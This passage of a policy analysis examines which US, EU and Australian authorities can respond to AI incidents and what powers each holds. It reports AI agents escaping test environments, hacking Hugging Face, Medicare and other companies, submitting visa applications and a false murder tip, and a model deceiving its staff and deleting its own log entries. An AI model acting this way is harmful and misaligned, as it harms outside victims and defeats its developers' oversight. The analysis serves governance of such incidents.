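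An authority might have found the source of the attack sooner by sending technical traces of it to the few developers with models capable of it and asking them to search their logs. This would have failed if the attacker had been running a downloaded model, but it would have taken little effort to try. The FBI could have sent such a request as part of identifying the attacker, and CISA as part of looking for others at risk, but neither has a specific duty to do so.

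### After the attacker had a name

Identifying OpenAI as the source of the breach weakened the FBI's claim to take charge. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", and that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint. Fischer and Presta (2026) explain in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the think tank CEPA, that the federal computer crime statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended this. They conclude that AI companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack. That goes too far, since a company can be liable for negligence without having committed a crime, but the intent requirement does explain why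 a criminal investigation might stall.

California's attorney general then announced an investigation, and the FTC opened one into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that had escaped their test environments. On August 24 the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They covered compliance with the AI Act in general, with extra questions for providers of the most capable models.

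By October the AI Office was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says the requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and a separate case in which an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that it remains uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

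Before July 21, no authority could reach the developer. Three months later, at least three authorities were investigating it under different laws, but none was responsible for helping Hugging Face.

### Who claimed the Claude actions

The developer, Anthropic, was the first to find out about Claude's actions on government and police websites, in late September, and it chose whom to tell. On Thursday, October 8, it told the State Department that a model under test had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). On Friday it briefed the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which issued its statement the same day. Anthropic published its own report late that day. The Philadelphia police also heard about the false murder tip in early October.

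The websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic said it had notified each one, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Existing rules would have treated each agency's case as a separate matter. The State Department could have told CISA if it suspected its systems were compromised, but an official told Axios that nobody had hacked or compromised them. The Philadelphia police received a false tip, which is a local matter. Neither agency could have known from its own records that the same company's models were contacting other agencies.

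The task force claimed authority over the whole matter. It called the events "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", told Anthropic to help the affected agencies and any Americans harmed, and said reporting was "not optional". But fraud normally requires someone who knows a statement is false, and the task force did not identify such a person. Curi and colleagues note that the task force also did not explain what would happen to a company that failed to report.

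The task force's demand for full public transparency also conflicted with what some victims wanted. Anthropic withheld the names of the agencies because some of those affected had asked it to. No rule determines whose wishes should prevail, but PPD-41 would favour the victims, since federal responders generally leave public disclosure to them.

Still, the task force was useful because it heard about all the events, which no sector agency could have done. Twenty visa applications and a false tip are each trivial, but together they suggest that the developer's limits on its test models were not working.

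### Partial claims and missing claims

Too many authorities could take charge of the Medicare breach. Services Australia was the victim, and Australia's national cyber security coordinator had an interest in any attack on a government system. The FBI could claim the case because the AI agent belonged to an American company. The AI Office could also claim it, since Article 55 does not require the harm to occur in the EU. Cal OES could claim it if the incident met California's definition.

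None of them had a duty to make sure Services Australia heard quickly. OpenAI's email to a public inbox took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A published address for urgent reports about AI agents would have saved most of those nine days, whatever severity level the breach deserved.

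Fischer and Presta also describe a case in which Google's model Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public almost two months later, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. An outside laboratory that runs a test may hold better records than the developer, but the state and EU rules on frontier models require the developer to report.

By contrast, no authority clearly has charge of the internal deception. It has no outside victim, so no sector agency is involved. It caused no harm that would interest the FTC, and a model deleting its own company's log entries is unlikely to be a matter for the FBI. The AI Office probably has no claim because the model is unreleased. Cal OES would have a claim if the deception demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk, which is uncertain. The developer could voluntarily report it to NIST,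 the NSA or CISA under their joint guidance on control incidents, but the guidance puts none of them in charge.

For most of the constructed developer's other failures, an authority can handle part of the problem. The FBI can investigate the weight theft, because stealing trade secrets is a federal crime, but nobody is responsible for preparing other companies for what the stolen model can do. In the bioweapon case, the police can deal with the user, but the AI Office is the only one of these authorities with a clear power to require the developer to fix its safeguards. In the US, the AI outage would involve three sector agencies, and CISA would connect them.

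The two remaining real failures are easier to assign to an authority. The espionage campaign fits PPD-41's division of work because it had human attackers and identifiable victims. The psychological harm falls mainly to consumer protection authorities such as the FTC and state attorneys general.

### Reports without powers

| Authority | Demand information | Test a model | Stop or restrict a model | Penalties |
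|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES, under SB 53 | No | No | No | No |
| California's attorney general | Yes, by subpoena | No | Only through a court | Up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, through a court |
| AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the EU market | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Commerce Department's AI centre (CAISSI) | No | By agreement | No | No |
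| White House task force | No | No | No | No |

Cal OES receives California's incident reports but has no power under SB 53 to investigate them. If a developer reports in one vague paragraph that a model deceived its staff, the office can ask for more detail, but the developer can decline. Only the attorney general can sue, and would first need a reason to suspect a violation, which a vague report may not provide.

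SB 53 also lets Cal OES designate a federal rule as a substitute if the rule's reporting standards are at least as strict. Developers could then meet California's reporting requirements by reporting under that rule. No binding federal rule currently meets that standard, and the task force's October statement contains no definitions or deadlines to compare with SB 53's.

The AI Office has the most complete set of powers. It can demand documents and fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer. If the documents are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can also require a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. Mätzler reports that the office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build products on other companies' models. These tools could help with incidents that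 a developer misses, such as the RubyGems attack.

These powers are weakest against the newest dangers. Withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop an agent that escapes from a test in California, because the model behind it may never have been on that market. Withdrawal would not affect a stolen copy either. In both cases the AI Office could still require better security, but only if the Act covers the model.

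### What authorities may share

A body with few powers can still be useful if it may pass its reports to a stronger one. SB 53 allows but does not require Cal OES and the attorney general to send incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". Before doing so, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

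The list does not include foreign governments, victims or other companies. If Cal OES had received a report on the Medicare breach, it would have had to go through the federal government to warn Australia. A report on the Hugging Face breach could have contained information that other companies needed. According to Willison, the agents had broken into Artifactory, a commercial program that stores software packages, through a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI told the program's maker about the flaw. If OpenAI had not, Cal OES could have told CISA, whose job includes warning others with the same weakness.

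SB 53 sets tighter limits on who can see the summaries that large developers submit about the risks of using their models internally. The list of recipients does not cover these summaries, and Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing because information about unreleased models is probably the most relevant to national security. They argue that this information loses much of its value if it stays in a state agency, and give Illinois as an example.

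There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a summary may describe a model's weaknesses and how the developer guards it, which could help a thief, and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. But these risks are a better argument for sharing the summaries with a few federal officials who hold security clearances than for keeping them from the federal government altogether.

CIRCIA will let CISA pass a company's report to other agencies, but regulators generally may not use it to bring an enforcement action against that company. That protection makes sharing less threatening for victims. State and EU rules on AI have no equivalent, so developers have to assume that a candid report may reach someone who can fine them.

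In the EU, a national authority that receives a report about a high-risk system must immediately notify the Commission. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" in other countries with which they have confidentiality arrangements. Arnold and Llerena see this as a way for the US to learn from reports to the AI Office, but they wrote in July that governments would first have to invest in a shared system.

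The phrase "regulatory authorities" could make it awkward to choose an American partner. The FTC clearly qualifies as a regulatory authority, and CISA probably will once it enforces CIRCIA. The White House task force wants such reports the most, but it doesn't regulate anyone.

### The task force and CAISSI without new legislation

The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority, budget or formal place in government, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). It answers to President Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Without a new law, it can ask companies for reports, criticise them in public and advise the president, who can direct federal agencies. Stan reports that at its October meeting it commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on three subjects, including "model control and accountability".

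Its leaders have more power in their other jobs. Jay Clayton, the chair, is also the Director of National Intelligence, whose office leads intelligence support under PPD-41. Emil Michael, who is building the reporting system, is a senior Pentagon official, and the Pentagon could make incident reports a condition of its contracts with AI companies. The Pentagon could enforce this without a new law, but only against companies that want the contracts.

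Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, also chairs the FTC, which can compel companies to produce documents and is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies are supposed to send the task force prompt and candid reports, but lawyers for a company under investigation would probably advise it to say as little as possible. The FTC is also investigating METR, one of the groups that did the most to explain the Hugging Face breach. That investigation could discourage outside researchers from taking on such work.

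The federal government's technical expertise on frontier models is concentrated in CAISSI, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It can test models with developers' consent, help write standards and advise other agencies. It could also help the FBI or CISA work out what kind of model was behind an attack. But it cannot require a developer to report an incident, hand over logs or stop a test.

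CAISSI's independence is also in question. White House officials recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Closer ties could get urgent findings to the president faster, but they could also make developers and foreign governments suspect that politics affects the centre's conclusions.

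### One lead agency or many

The main argument for a single lead agency is that one model can cause trouble in many sectors at once. The Claude actions looked trivial to each agency that received one. In the AI outage, Health and Human Services would see postponed operations and the Energy Department a power cut, and neither would have reason to examine the model. An agency that received every report could see the connection. Developers would also have a single agency to contact, which OpenAI lacked when it tried to warn Australia.

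A second reason is that few people can work out from an agent's logs why it attacked something, and most of them work for the developers. Spreading the rest among all the sector agencies and three states would leave each with too few. Arnold and Llerena argue that the federal government should take the lead on unreleased models and threats to national security, because states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy.

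One argument for leaving each sector's own authority in charge is that it knows how to help the people affected. When a hospital loses its triage system, health officials know which patients are most at risk and which nearby hospitals have room, and an AI agency would not. Sector regulators already have legal powers and working relationships with the companies they oversee, which a new agency would need years to acquire.

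Relying on a single agency also means that its problems can weaken the whole response. If CISA, the obvious candidate a few years ago, had been the only agency allowed to respond to AI incidents, its recent staff cuts would have weakened the response in every sector. Several authorities with overlapping claims waste effort, but one may notice what another misses or prefers to ignore. In the Hugging Face case, Cal OES said that the breach did not meet California's threshold, but the state's attorney general opened an investigation anyway.

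The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because sector agencies are better at helping victims and a central body is better at examining models. The EU already divides the work roughly this way, with the AI Office supervising general-purpose models and national authorities handling most high-risk systems. The president could do the same under PPD-41 by adding a fourth task, examining the model, and choosing one agency to lead it.

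The agency in charge of that task would not need to be a regulator. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American plane crashes and can subpoena evidence, but it only recommends changes, which the Federal Aviation Administration can then order. Because the board does not regulate airlines, it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. CAISSI has the right expertise for a similar role, but only Congress could give it subpoena power and protect it from White House control. The FRONTIER Act would create a new office in the same department as CAISSI, but would not give that office subpoena power.
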